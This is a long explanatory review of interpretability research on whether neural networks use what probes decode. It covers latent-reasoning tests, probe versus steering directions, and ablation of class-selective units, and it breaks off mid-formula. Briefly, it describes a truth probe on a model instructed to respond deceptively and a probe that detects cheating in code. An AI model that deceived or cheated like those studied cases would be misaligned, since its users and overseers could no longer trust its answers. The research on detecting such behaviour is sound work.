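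Removing a model's thoughts can sharply reduce its accuracy on one task and barely change it on another. In a preprint, *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small with Coconut and CODI on two tasks, then removed the thoughts at test time. On a task that involved following links through a graph, Coconut scored 98.0% with its thoughts and 97.8% without them, while CODI scored 80.0% both times. On arithmetic word problems, Coconut fell from 35.7% to 7.7% and CODI from 41.8% to 25.6%. However, a version of Coconut with a disturbed training schedule did better on arithmetic without its thoughts, rising from 30.8% to 39.1%.

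Earlier researchers had also found some of the most suggestive patterns in Coconut's thoughts on the graph task. As the thoughts proceeded, the model gave more probability to the nodes that led to the target, which looked like a search through possible paths. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control model, which scored 95.4%. The control had followed the same training schedule but used learned placeholder tokens instead of feeding its hidden states back, so the pattern did not depend on the feedback that was supposed to explain it.

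Aswal and colleagues object to dividing thoughts into used and unused. They found the directions in each thought to which the loss was most sensitive. On the graph task, deleting these directions did not reduce accuracy, but strongly amplifying them changed the answers of Coconut and the control significantly more often than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that use is a matter of degree. However, the strongest amplification was 100-fold, and a change that extreme shows only that the model can respond to a direction, not that it does so in normal operation. They acknowledge that such interventions can take a model outside its usual range.

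Wei and colleagues tested two systems whose vectors have a stronger training signal. Both learn from images of written solutions. Render-of-Thought (RoT) trains continuous vectors to match the visual features of those images, while DLR uses a limited vocabulary of discrete codes. They compared both with their own system, CALR, on 300 school mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The question was visible throughout.

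| System | Own latents | Latents from another problem | Latents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoT | 43 | 42 | 1 |
| DLR | 53 | 53 | 51 |
| CALR | 64.3 | 1.4 | Below 2 |

Wei and colleagues report that intermediate reasoning can be recovered from DLR's codes, but the model answers almost as well without them. When they hid the question from the answering step and left the codes in place, accuracy fell to 1%. RoT behaves like the network with a fixed signal. It fails without its vectors, but one constant set of vectors works for every problem, and decoding them yields no worked solution.

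DLR's training may still have helped, even if its codes contribute almost nothing when it answers. In the same preprint, DLR scored 48.0% on the full test set, while the underlying model scored 26.2% after ordinary training to answer directly. Some of this gain may come from what the shared weights learned while the model was training to produce the codes, but the comparison cannot establish this because the two training procedures differ in other ways. Wei and colleagues also tested their own reproduction of DLR rather than the original.

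To make CALR use its latents, its developers removed the direct route from question to answer during part of the training. A separate reader had to recover the answer from the latents without the question, and the developers sometimes hid the question from the model's own answering step too. In an early stage of training, adding the separate reader raised accuracy from 39.7% to 46.8%, and hiding the question raised it further to 52.2%. In the finished system, hiding the question at test time lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points.

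The swap result is strong evidence that CALR's answers depend on content specific to each problem, but whether they depend on the reasoning is less clear. Text decoded from the latents contained 74% of the intermediate values for the right problem and 7% of those for a different one, but the same decoder had supervised the latents in training. The latents might also contain the final answer, which a swap would replace along with the steps.

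Latent vectors can lose their content even without a VAE's penalty. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) reports that Coconut's vectors for different inputs became nearly identical after two steps. The paper's own method builds better vectors, and removing latent reasoning from it lowered average accuracy by 11.3 points in a 3-billion-parameter model and 7.2 points in an 8-billion-parameter model. But when the researchers left out the stage that improves the vectors, the larger model scored 45.3%, lower than the 61.6% it scored with no latent reasoning.

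### A close match that did not help

Training a state to resemble one that a network already uses does not guarantee that the network can use the copy. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tried to pass a reasoning state from a small language model, Pythia-160M, to the larger Pythia-410M. They trained a linear map to convert the smaller model's activations into the larger model's. The converted vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the real ones, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Neither language model was trained further, so the larger one was not trained to use the converted vectors.

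On 396 questions that require combining several facts, the receiver alone was right 8.8% of the time. Adding a small amount of the translated vector gave 9.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.4 to +1.3 points for the difference. Replacing the receiver's own activation with the translation reduced accuracy to 0.3%. The map had learned to match only the direction of the vectors, and its outputs had an average length of 0.85, compared with about 69 for the receiver's activations. Correcting the length raised accuracy only to 0.8%, so the mismatch in length explained little of the drop. When Zhang and Xin put the receiver's own activation back through the same procedure, accuracy stayed at 8.8%, so the procedure itself did not cause the drop.

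Replacing the receiver's state with a translated vector of 0.97 similarity badly damaged its performance, so these vectors were not epiphenomenal. The result shows that a high similarity score does not guarantee useful content. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether translations can help, because the receiver already had the full question and its context, and text written by the sender did no better than no message (8.3%). The smaller model may have had nothing useful to pass on.

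### An input that a model depends on but does not need

*Does a Prosody-Trained Representation Help Beyond Trainable Fusion?* (Moon and Brenner, 2026), a preprint on speech recognition, combined retraining with the other three tests. Prosody is the pitch, loudness and rhythm of speech, and it might help a recogniser with slurred words. Moon and Brenner trained an encoder to describe each 20 milliseconds of speech with 64 numbers, scoring it on how well these predicted pitch, loudness and three related properties. It did well on recordings from new collections, with correlations of about 0.99 for loudness and 0.79 to 0.94 for pitch.

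They then froze the encoder and used new trainable modules to feed its output into a recogniser built on HuBERT, an existing speech model. A control recogniser had the same modules and number of trainable weights, but its modules received only zeros from the start of training. A baseline recogniser had none of these modules. The table shows differences in word error rate in percentage points, and a positive number means more errors.

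| Speech collection | Zero-input control vs baseline | Prosody vs zero-input control | Prosody shuffled in time | Prosody from another utterance | Prosody set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckeye | −1.45 | +0.07 | +0.17 | +0.42 | +4.85 |
| Switchboard | −0.71 | −0.09 | +0.30 | +1.06 | +16.93 |
| AMI | −0.89 | 0.00 | +0.35 | +1.01 | +12.77 |

The second column shows that the improvement over the baseline came from the extra modules, because a recogniser that had never received prosody did just as well. A comparison with the baseline alone would have wrongly suggested that prosody helps. The last three columns show how the trained prosody model performed when its input was changed without retraining. Prosody from the wrong utterance significantly increased errors in all three collections, so the model did use information specific to each utterance. Time-shuffling had a smaller effect,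 which was not statistically significant on Buckeye.

This is the redundant network from the earlier table. Moon and Brenner suggest that HuBERT's own activations may already contain similar information, which the control could use instead. The zero test is the least informative here, despite its large numbers, because the prosody model had never received zeros in training. The control had received only zeros and worked well.

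### When the extra loss changes what the network does

An auxiliary loss is more likely to help when the scored state lies on the path to the output and the main loss has trouble shaping it. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026, preprint) studied this with small artificial tasks. In one, an agent and a random process take turns, in an unpredictable order, to add digits to a binary number. The agent, a recurrent network like an LSTM, earns a reward only if the final number is divisible by 5. To play well, it has to track the remainder, which it never sees.

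Allchin added one extra symbol at every step, which revealed the current remainder with 10% probability and was otherwise random. An auxiliary head had to predict this symbol from the agent's hidden state before the symbol appeared. A control agent received the same symbols but had no prediction loss. The auxiliary loss raised the probe's accuracy from 38 to 47 points above that of always guessing the most common remainder. On sequences of familiar length, reward rose only from 0.90 to 0.93 of the best achievable. On sequences at least twice as long as any in training, it rose from 0.61 to 0.80. These figures are averages over five training runs, and the result on long sequences varied considerably between runs (±0.14).

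Here the auxiliary head and the part of the network that chooses actions read the same hidden state, and the agent needs the remainder to play well. Allchin also tested whether agents trained with auxiliary losses used the information. In seven such agents, editing the hidden state along the decoded direction produced the correct action for the new state in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits of the same size.

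The benefit depended on how much the agent had already learned from the reward. In a related experiment, the auxiliary loss scored predictions of the true remainder. This changed the agent's reward by −0.01 for divisibility by 2 and +0.03 for divisibility by 3, where reward alone was nearly enough, and by +0.43 for divisibility by 11.

An auxiliary loss can also do harm when the model constantly uses the state it trains. In the preprint *Revisiting Auxiliary Losses for Conditional Depth Routing*, Lin (2026) examined a gate that scores every token at certain layers of a language model with 157.5 million parameters. The half of the tokens with the highest scores receive the full computation, and the rest receive a reduced version. Two auxiliary losses trained these scores to match an estimate of how much each token would benefit from the full computation. Removing both losses improved the model's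 predictions in all three training runs for both gate designs Lin tried.

Lin suggests that the target was wrong. The estimate assumed that every later layer would give the token the full computation, but later layers did so for only half the tokens. A gate could therefore match its target closely and still make poor choices. Lin presents this as a working hypothesis and lists other explanations that the data cannot rule out.

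## Why the direction that reads a concept best may not move the output

A linear probe's weights form a vector in the same space as the activation, so researchers who have trained a probe often steer with the same vector. If the output stays the same, the network may still use the concept, even when the probe is perfect, because the weights that read a concept best depend on whatever else the activation contains.

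Suppose one microphone picks up a singer and the hum of a fan, and a second picks up only the hum. Subtracting the second signal from the first isolates the singer, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The second microphone gets a weight only because its signal cancels the hum. If the singer gets louder, only the first signal changes, so the change points along (1, 0). A probe's weights are a filter like (1, −1), so they can differ from a steering direction, which is a displacement like (1, 0).

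### A perfect probe along which nothing happens

Suppose the activation is a pair of numbers, h = (s + n, n), where the concept s is either 1 or −1 and n is random noise unrelated to s. The rest of the network adds the two numbers, so the output is s + 2n.

The probe w = (1, −1) computes h₁ − h₂, which always equals s. Adding α times this direction gives (s + n + α, n − α), and the output is still s + 2n. Projecting the direction out leaves n + s/2 in both places, which also sums to s + 2n. An edit can even reverse the probe's reading without changing the output. When s = 1, adding (−1, 1) gives (n, n + 1), which the probe reads as −1.

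The output still depends on s, because for any given n it is 2 higher when s is 1 than when s is −1. The average activation is (1, 0) when s is 1 and (−1, 0) when s is −1, so the difference between the means is (2, 0). Subtracting this difference from an activation with s = 1 gives (n − 1, n), which is the activation the network would have had if s had been −1, so the output falls by 2.

In the adding network described earlier, a probe could read i + j from a unit that had no effect on the output, because its output weight was zero. Here both numbers feed the output equally. An experimenter who tried only the probe direction would wrongly report that the network holds s without using it. A null result along a probe direction shows only that pushing in that direction does not change the output.

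The example depends on the network using n, or at least not removing it. "Noise" here means only that n interferes with the probe's estimate of s. If training had rewarded the network for reporting s alone, cancelling n would have made its output more accurate, just as it does for the probe. The network would then have learned to compute h₁ − h₂, and steering along the probe would have worked.

### From the filter to the pattern

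The example has a general form. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activations with and without the concept, and let Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀ be the mean difference. Let Σ_W be the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how the numbers in the activation vary together among examples of the same class. The Fisher discriminant is the direction

w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ.

Fisher's linear discriminant maximises the variance of the probe's score between classes relative to the variance within them. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC. Multiplying by Σ_W⁻¹, the inverse of the within-class covariance, cancels noise, but it can also give a large weight to a coordinate of the activation that doesn't change with the concept.

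Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, a preprint, connect the two directions with a regularised family:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. A large λ swamps the covariance and gives the mean difference, while a small one gives more weight to cancelling noise. Some regularisation is necessary anyway, because language models have thousands of numbers per activation and the researchers had fewer labelled examples than that, so Σ_W has no inverse.

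In the two-number example, if n has variance v, the formula gives the direction (v + λ, −v). The next table shows how this direction changes as λ goes from one end of its range to the other, for normally distributed noise with v = 4. The last column gives the change in the output for a push of length 1.

| λ | Direction | AUROC as a probe | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | (1, −1) | 1.00 | 0 |
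| v/3 | (4, −3) | 0.998 | 0.20 |
| v | (2, −1) | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 3v | (4, −1) | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The worst probe in the table is the best steering direction. A push along (1, 1) would have an even larger effect, 1.41, but it would change n and leave s unchanged. This is one reason a successful push needs controls before it counts as evidence of use.

A 2014 result by Stefan Haufe and colleagues, who were working on brain imaging, converts a filter into the corresponding displacement, which they call an activation pattern. As Sadeghi and Becker state it, the pattern is proportional to Σ_h w, where Σ_h is the covariance of the activations across both classes together. If a share π of the examples has the concept, then

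Σ_h = Σ_W + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ.

Multiplying this by the Fisher discriminant gives

Σ_h Σ_W⁻¹Δμ = [1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ]Δμ.

The expression in square brackets is a single number, so the pattern of the best filter points along the mean difference. In the example with equal classes, Σ_h has rows (1 + v, v) and (v, v), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0) for any v. Anyone with a probe and its training activations can do the same multiplication before steering.

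### Separate optima in three language models

Whether this matters in practice depends on how language models arrange their activations. Sadeghi and Becker tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B on two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. For truthfulness, they used true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and measured how much steering raised the log-probability of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they cut Yelp reviews short, added "Overall, the experience was", and measured the shift towards words like "great" and away from words like "terrible".

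Pushing a model's activations harder along a direction usually has a larger effect on everything the model does, so comparing directions at equal strength would favour whichever one disrupts the model most. Sadeghi and Becker instead pushed along each direction as hard as they could without exceeding the same small limit on side effects. They measured side effects as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the push, on 200 unrelated sentences.

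The table shows which member of the family worked best for each task in the main experiment. The unit τ is the average within-class variance per number, which equals v in the example. The last two columns give the steering effect at λ = τ as a percentage of the effect of the mean difference. In most cases, λ = τ is close to the best probe. The steering prompts in the main experiment differed somewhat from the probing texts, so a control run used matching texts.

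| Concept | Model | Best λ for probing | Best λ for steering | Effect at τ, main run | Effect at τ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 100% | 54% |

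The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference scored only 0.60 to 0.89 when used as a probe. Yet steering worked best with directions closer to the mean difference in all six cases, and still did with matched texts. The 130% for Gemma arose because the control removed an instruction from the prompt, which cut the effect of the mean difference, the baseline for comparison, from 0.56 to 0.19.

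A simple model explains much of this. Suppose that only the part of a push that lies along Δμ affects the behaviour. A direction's effect should then be proportional to its cosine with Δμ, multiplied by the strength that the budget allows. At the probe end, the cosines were only 0.25 to 0.46, and the budget allowed pushes only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as along Δμ. Across the family, the predicted and measured effects had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00. The model predicts how the effect varies across the family better than it predicts the effect's size. For truthfulness at λ = τ, it predicts 38% in Llama and 33% in Gemma, but the measured figures were 21% and 64%.

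Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, using a coarser set of six directions, for a total of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for probing. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where steering along the mean difference had little effect. Their rule compares the ranges of directions within one standard error of the best, and it allows the ranges for probing and steering to overlap. In 55 combinations they did not overlap. The 60 results are far from independent, because they come from three models and two sets of texts. The probes were also computed from the formula above, and a probe trained by logistic regression on few examples can point in a different direction.

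Every probe direction in the main run had some effect on the output, unlike (1, −1) in the example, which has none. For a third concept, "unknown", there was often little or no gap between the effects of the probe direction and the mean difference. This concept separated trivia questions that the model could answer from those it could not. On questions where the models had been giving inconsistent wrong answers, steering along the mean difference raised the rate of "I don't know" responses by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Steering along the probe direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points.

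Filters and displacements also have to be converted differently when researchers transfer them to another model. If the second microphone's signal is recorded in millivolts instead of volts, a given displacement along it becomes 1,000 times larger, but the microphone's weight in the filter has to become 1,000 times smaller. Similarly, if a matrix M converts model A's activations into model B's, a steering direction δ becomes Mδ. A probe w becomes Nᵀw, where N is the matrix that converts B's activations h back into A's, because wᵀ(Nh) = (Nᵀw)ᵀh.

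Sadeghi and Becker used maps fitted on neutral text to transfer probes and mean differences between models. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. The transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 pairings. These percentages measure different things, and nine of the pairings were inconclusive by criteria set in advance. Still, agreement between models on how to read a concept does not guarantee that a steering direction will work after transfer.

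### Splitting a truth probe into features

A probe direction may change a model's output even if many of the features most closely aligned with it have little effect. In the preprint *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in a truth probe on one layer of Gemma-2-9B. They instructed the model to respond deceptively to factual statements and recorded whether it replied "True" or "False".

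The probe distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Projecting its direction out of the activation changed 18.1% of the answers, so this direction, unlike (1, −1), affects the output. This may be because the method regresses the activations on the truth labels, which gives something close to a mean difference. Regressing the labels on the activations would have given a filter.

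To split up the probe's direction w, Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learned feature directions. For features with directions dᵢ and strengths fᵢ, the probe's reading is approximately the sum of fᵢ(w·dᵢ). They ranked the SAE's 16,384 features by the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. They also ranked them by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which estimates how much the output would respond to a small change in the feature.

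The two rankings had little in common. They shared 12 of their top 100 features, and the overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features. This is still far more than chance, which would give fewer than one shared feature in the top 100.

They then deleted sets of features and counted how many answers changed. According to the abstract, deleting shared features changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe ranked highly, but the 27% comes from a set of 54 features. Deleting larger shared sets changed more answers, up to 31% for 96 features, before the rate fell. The comparison below uses sets of 16 features throughout.

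| Features deleted | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The set of features most aligned with the probe can include shared features. When Tiwari and colleagues excluded these and compared sets of 23 features, the shared set changed 10.5% of answers, the probe-only set 5.9%, and a random set 1.0%. When they ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed, with the shared set changing 12.2% of answers and the probe-only set 8.5%.

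The top row of the table complicates the claim in the preprint's title. Tiwari and colleagues chose the features in that row by how much they contributed to the probe's reading, fᵢ(w·dᵢ), instead of by alignment alone. Only 3 of the 16 were among the features most aligned with the probe, yet deleting all 16 changed nearly as many answers as deleting the whole direction. A feature can align closely with a probe but seldom be active, so deleting it usually removes nothing. But inactivity can't be the whole explanation, because deleting the most aligned features removed 13.9% of the activation's length on average, compared with 5.7% for the shared ones. Tiwari and colleagues limit their claim to rankings that ignore activity.

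Most of the changed answers also moved in the same direction. In one run with the shared set, 86 answers went from "True" to "False" and 4 went the other way, while the share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. These features push the model towards saying "True", and deleting them did not make it more honest. When the researchers tried the method on a second probe, which detects cheating in code written by another model, the SAE preserved only 26% of the probe's signal. Deleting features could not have shown much in that case, and the researchers did not use it to draw causal conclusions.

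### Readable at every checkpoint and hardly ever steerable

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), a single-author preprint, draws a much stronger conclusion from steering along probes. Xun studied Pythia, a family of language models released with copies saved during training, called checkpoints. Xun took six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000, and trained probes to predict the correct answer in four kinds of artificial task. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.990 in every model from step 1,000 onwards.

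Xun then added the probe direction to the activation and measured how much the correct answer's score changed relative to that of its best competitor. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect was within two standard deviations of the average effect of random directions. Four of the other five effects were negative, all in the first 2,000 steps. Xun concludes that representations become readable before they become causal, and that the variable is "increasingly ignored by the readout" as training continues.

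The experiment never steers along the mean difference, so it can't distinguish a variable that the output ignores from one like s in the example. Xun defends the probe direction as the "minimum-energy path" for pushing the representation, and it is the shortest way to change the probe's reading. In the example, reversing that reading takes a push of length 1.41 along (−1, 1) or one of length 2 along the mean difference, but only the longer push gives the network an activation that it would have had with the other value of s. Xun also reports that stronger pushes did no better. This is evidence that the pushes weren't too weak, but it doesn't show that their direction was right, because no push along (1, −1) would move the output in the example, however strong.

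The negative effects may have a similar explanation. If the output in the example were h₁ + 2h₂, it would equal s + 3n and would still rise with s. Pushing along the probe would lower it, because the probe's negative weight is on h₂, which has twice the weight of h₁ in the output. Nobody has tested whether this happened in Pythia.

Xun's measurements suggest that the larger models came to use the variable. The 2.8-billion-parameter model's answer scores separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.534 at step 1,000 and 0.968 at the end of training, so by then its output depended heavily on the variable or on something closely related to it. Steering along the probe still had no detectable effect. The information may have reached the output along another direction in the same activation, or bypassed that activation altogether.

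The claim of increasing neglect rests on dividing the effect of a fixed-length push by the typical size of the activation's component along the probe. In the largest model, that component grew 57-fold during training, which shrinks the ratio even if the output remains just as sensitive to the push. If the response is roughly linear, a component 57 times larger contributes 57 times as much to the output, so it would make more sense to multiply the two figures than to divide them. The largest effect in the study was only 0.016, about half the typical effect of a random push in the two largest models, so a small real effect in those models would have been hard to detect.

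The other half of the conclusion, that readability comes first, is doubtful because the probe's targets were too easy to decode. Scores had reached their ceiling at the earliest checkpoint, when the models could barely do the tasks. Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks showed how much a probe can recover from the input alone, but Xun includes no untrained model for comparison. If the answer was already decodable from the prompt before training began, the probe scores are weak evidence of what the models had learned. Xun also reports that internal readability led in all 11 cases that could be ordered, but nothing could have come before a score that was at its maximum from the start.

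The remaining finding is close to Sadeghi and Becker's, but extends it over the course of training. A direction can detect a concept very well and still be a poor way to control the output, and more training did not reliably change that in these models.

### Predicting which concepts can be steered

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes that alignment with the output layer may be a better guide to steering than a probe's accuracy. The output layer is the matrix that turns a model's final activation into a score for every token. The method applies this matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, a technique known as the logit lens, and counts how often the correct next token gets the highest score.

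Adding a direction d to an activation should change the token scores by roughly the output layer's result for d alone. In the two-number example, the output layer adds the numbers, which gives 0 for (1, −1) and 1 for (1, 0). This correctly predicts that pushing along the second direction changes the output and pushing along the first does not.

Billa's preprint tested this in five models on 24 simple two-way distinctions, such as which continent a place is on, and steered with the mean difference. Concepts with a higher peak score on the logit lens were easier to steer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Without the concepts that scored near zero on both measures, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. The correlation held only when the concepts were comparable. On an earlier, more varied set of tasks,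 with different numbers of possible answers, it was 0.18 and not statistically significant.

A trained probe would not have helped in choosing which layer to steer. In Gemma-2-2B, it was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering in the early layers had no effect. Billa had to steer at layer 22 of 26 to make the model place Big Ben in Paris, and the same procedure at layer 13 did nothing. This steering was along the mean difference, so a null result with that direction also doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the information, since later layers work only from what earlier layers pass on.

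The predictor made some mistakes. Gender had a high score, 0.50, but steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012, partly because that probability was already about 0.4. Whether a number is odd or even scored 0.27 but could hardly be steered. When its steering direction was passed through the output layer, the token "odd" ranked 13,440th.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested a different predictor, the separation between positive and negative examples, on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, from personality traits to impersonations of Marie Curie. They expected behaviours with a larger separation to be easier to steer, but the correlation was −0.045. They don't make clear whether they measured this separation in the activations or in ratings of the text. The kind of behaviour mattered more. Steering did slightly better than a written instruction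 for personality traits (average ratings of 90.8 and 87.9 out of 100) but much worse for public figures (51.4 and 89.1).

Billa mainly tested single-token answers and presents a demonstration with refusals in one small model as preliminary evidence that the principle extends further. Alignment with the output layer may still predict little about behaviour that spans many tokens. Sadeghi and Becker's comparison of layers fits Billa's account for sentiment, which they measured through the next word. The effect of the mean difference in Llama rose from 0.300 at layer 10 to 1.135 at layer 28. For truthfulness, which they measured over whole answers, the effect fell from 0.455 to 0.011 between the same layers, although the best probe at layer 28 still had an AUROC of 0.937.

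## Testing for use by removing the decoded property

If a network uses a property, deleting that property from its activations should change what the network does. Researchers first deleted single units (individual numbers in an activation), and later the directions that probes find. Many of the results are difficult to interpret because it is hard to delete all of one property and nothing else.

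### Deleting class-selective units

In a network that classifies images, some units respond far more strongly to one class than to the others. An observer can read the class from such a unit, so it is tempting to assume that the network relies on it too. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this assumption. They scored each unit by

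selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8.

They then set units to zero one at a time in three networks and measured how the loss on test images changed. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was 0.095. In an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers. In a 50-layer network for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, deleting highly selective units did no more harm than deleting unselective ones.

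The selectivity score misses units that carry a little information about many classes, so Morcos and colleagues repeated the comparison with mutual information, which counts such units, and got similar results. They also found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero, perhaps because many of these units are at zero most of the time.

A measure that averages over all classes can miss a unit that matters for one of them. If deleting a unit made an ImageNet network fail on a single class and changed nothing else, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that some units matter for the accuracy of particular classes. They also found that units were more specialised than random directions in the same activations, although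 the difference for overall accuracy was small.

Deleting units one at a time also misses properties that several units share. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites an earlier study in which selectivity looked unhelpful when the researchers deleted single units but beneficial when they deleted many together.

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, set groups of units to zero in four networks trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101) and trained a probe on each group. For each layer and image class, they sorted the units into 16 equal groups by how much more the units responded to that class than to others and how active they were overall. They measured the effect of zeroing a group by counting how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all the classes.

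Probes did best on groups that responded either much more or much less to the class than to other classes, but deleting most of these groups had little effect. Deleting the group that was both the most selective and the most active lowered the class's rank the most. In AlexNet, deleting this group from one layer lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places, whereas "junco", a small bird, never fell by more than 60. In MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, other groups mattered as well. Activity may matter partly because of the test itself, since setting a very active unit to zero changes it more than setting a nearly inactive one to zero.

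AlKhamissi et al. (2022) report a similar result in *Epiphenomenal representations of abstract rules in a connectionist model*. They trained an agent that had a recurrent network and an associative memory on a neuroscience task in which the correct response depends on the current rule. Some units in the recurrent network came to represent the rule, much as some neurons in the brain do. Deleting these units had little effect on performance, although deleting other units in the same network could severely degrade it.

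This matters for neuroscience because researchers often have only two pieces of evidence about a brain region: recordings in which its neurons represent a rule, and a drop in performance when the region is damaged. From the same evidence about this agent, they could wrongly conclude that the rule neurons guide its behaviour. The conference abstract gives no numbers, so it is unclear how small the effect was or what carried the rule instead.

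### Units that a network needs only early in training

Deleting a unit from a trained network can't show whether the network would have learned equally well without that unit. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) makes this point about the studies of selective units, which all deleted units after training. Leavitt and Morcos instead discouraged selectivity during training by adding a term to the loss, and found that networks did not strictly need selectivity.

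Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, asked why selective units develop if networks can do without them. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on ImageNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the training data. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. It soon fell back in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

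At different points in training, they deleted more and more units, starting with the most selective, and compared the damage with that from deleting units in random order. In the last group of layers, deleting the selective units did more damage throughout. In the early and middle layers, random deletion always did more damage. Deleting the selective units in those layers was more harmful in the first epochs than later, though this was less clear in one of the three groups.

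Ranadive and colleagues then penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers only. A strong penalty from the start lowered accuracy throughout training. When the same penalty began at the fifth epoch, the network did almost as well as one trained without it, and even starting after one epoch did little harm. They conclude that selective units in these layers are left over from a brief period when the network needed them.

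"Needed" may be too strong. A penalty one-twentieth as large made little difference no matter when it began, and when the researchers switched off the strong penalty after the first few epochs, the networks slowly recovered over more than 20 epochs. Early in training, both the penalty and a term that encouraged selectivity also made the network favour some classes over others. Some of the harm may therefore come from disturbing an unstable stage of training. Still, the timing shows that a unit can help train a network and be dispensable once training is finished.

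### Projecting out one probe after another

Most properties that interest researchers don't belong to single units. A probe for tense may draw on hundreds of numbers in an activation, so the natural thing to delete is the probe's direction. But after one deletion, a new probe trained on the remainder will often still succeed by using a different direction. Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020 in *Null It Out*, keeps deleting until new probes fail:

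1. Train a linear probe for the property and take its weight vector w.
2. Project w out of every activation. The probe now gives every input the same score.
3. Train a new probe on the altered activations.
4. If the new probe does no better than guessing the most common label, stop. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the new probe's weights.

The nullspace of a probe is the set of activations for which w·h is zero, and step 2 moves each activation to the nearest point in that set. If the columns of U are the deleted directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1, the whole procedure computes h′ = h − UUᵀh. For a property with more than two labels, the probe has one weight vector per label, so one round can remove several directions.

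The earlier two-number example, with activation (s + n, n) and output s + 2n, shows what can go wrong. Removing only the concept s would change the output to 2n. Projecting out the best probe, (1, −1), leaves the output unchanged, and s is still weakly decodable from the sum of the two numbers. The next round projects out (1, 1), which leaves nothing. The probes now fail, but the output has lost both n and s, so an experimenter can't attribute the change in behaviour to s.

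### Erasing a property in one step

Repeated training is unnecessary if the aim is only to defeat linear probes. For a yes-or-no property, it is enough to give both classes the same average activation, because a linear probe's average score is then the same for both. The usual probe losses are convex, so spreading scores around their average cannot reduce the average loss. No linear probe can therefore achieve a lower loss than one that gives every input the same score.

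LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, makes the averages equal with a single formula. For a yes-or-no property it is

h′ = h − [ΔμᵀΣ_h⁻¹(h − μ) / ΔμᵀΣ_h⁻¹Δμ] Δμ,

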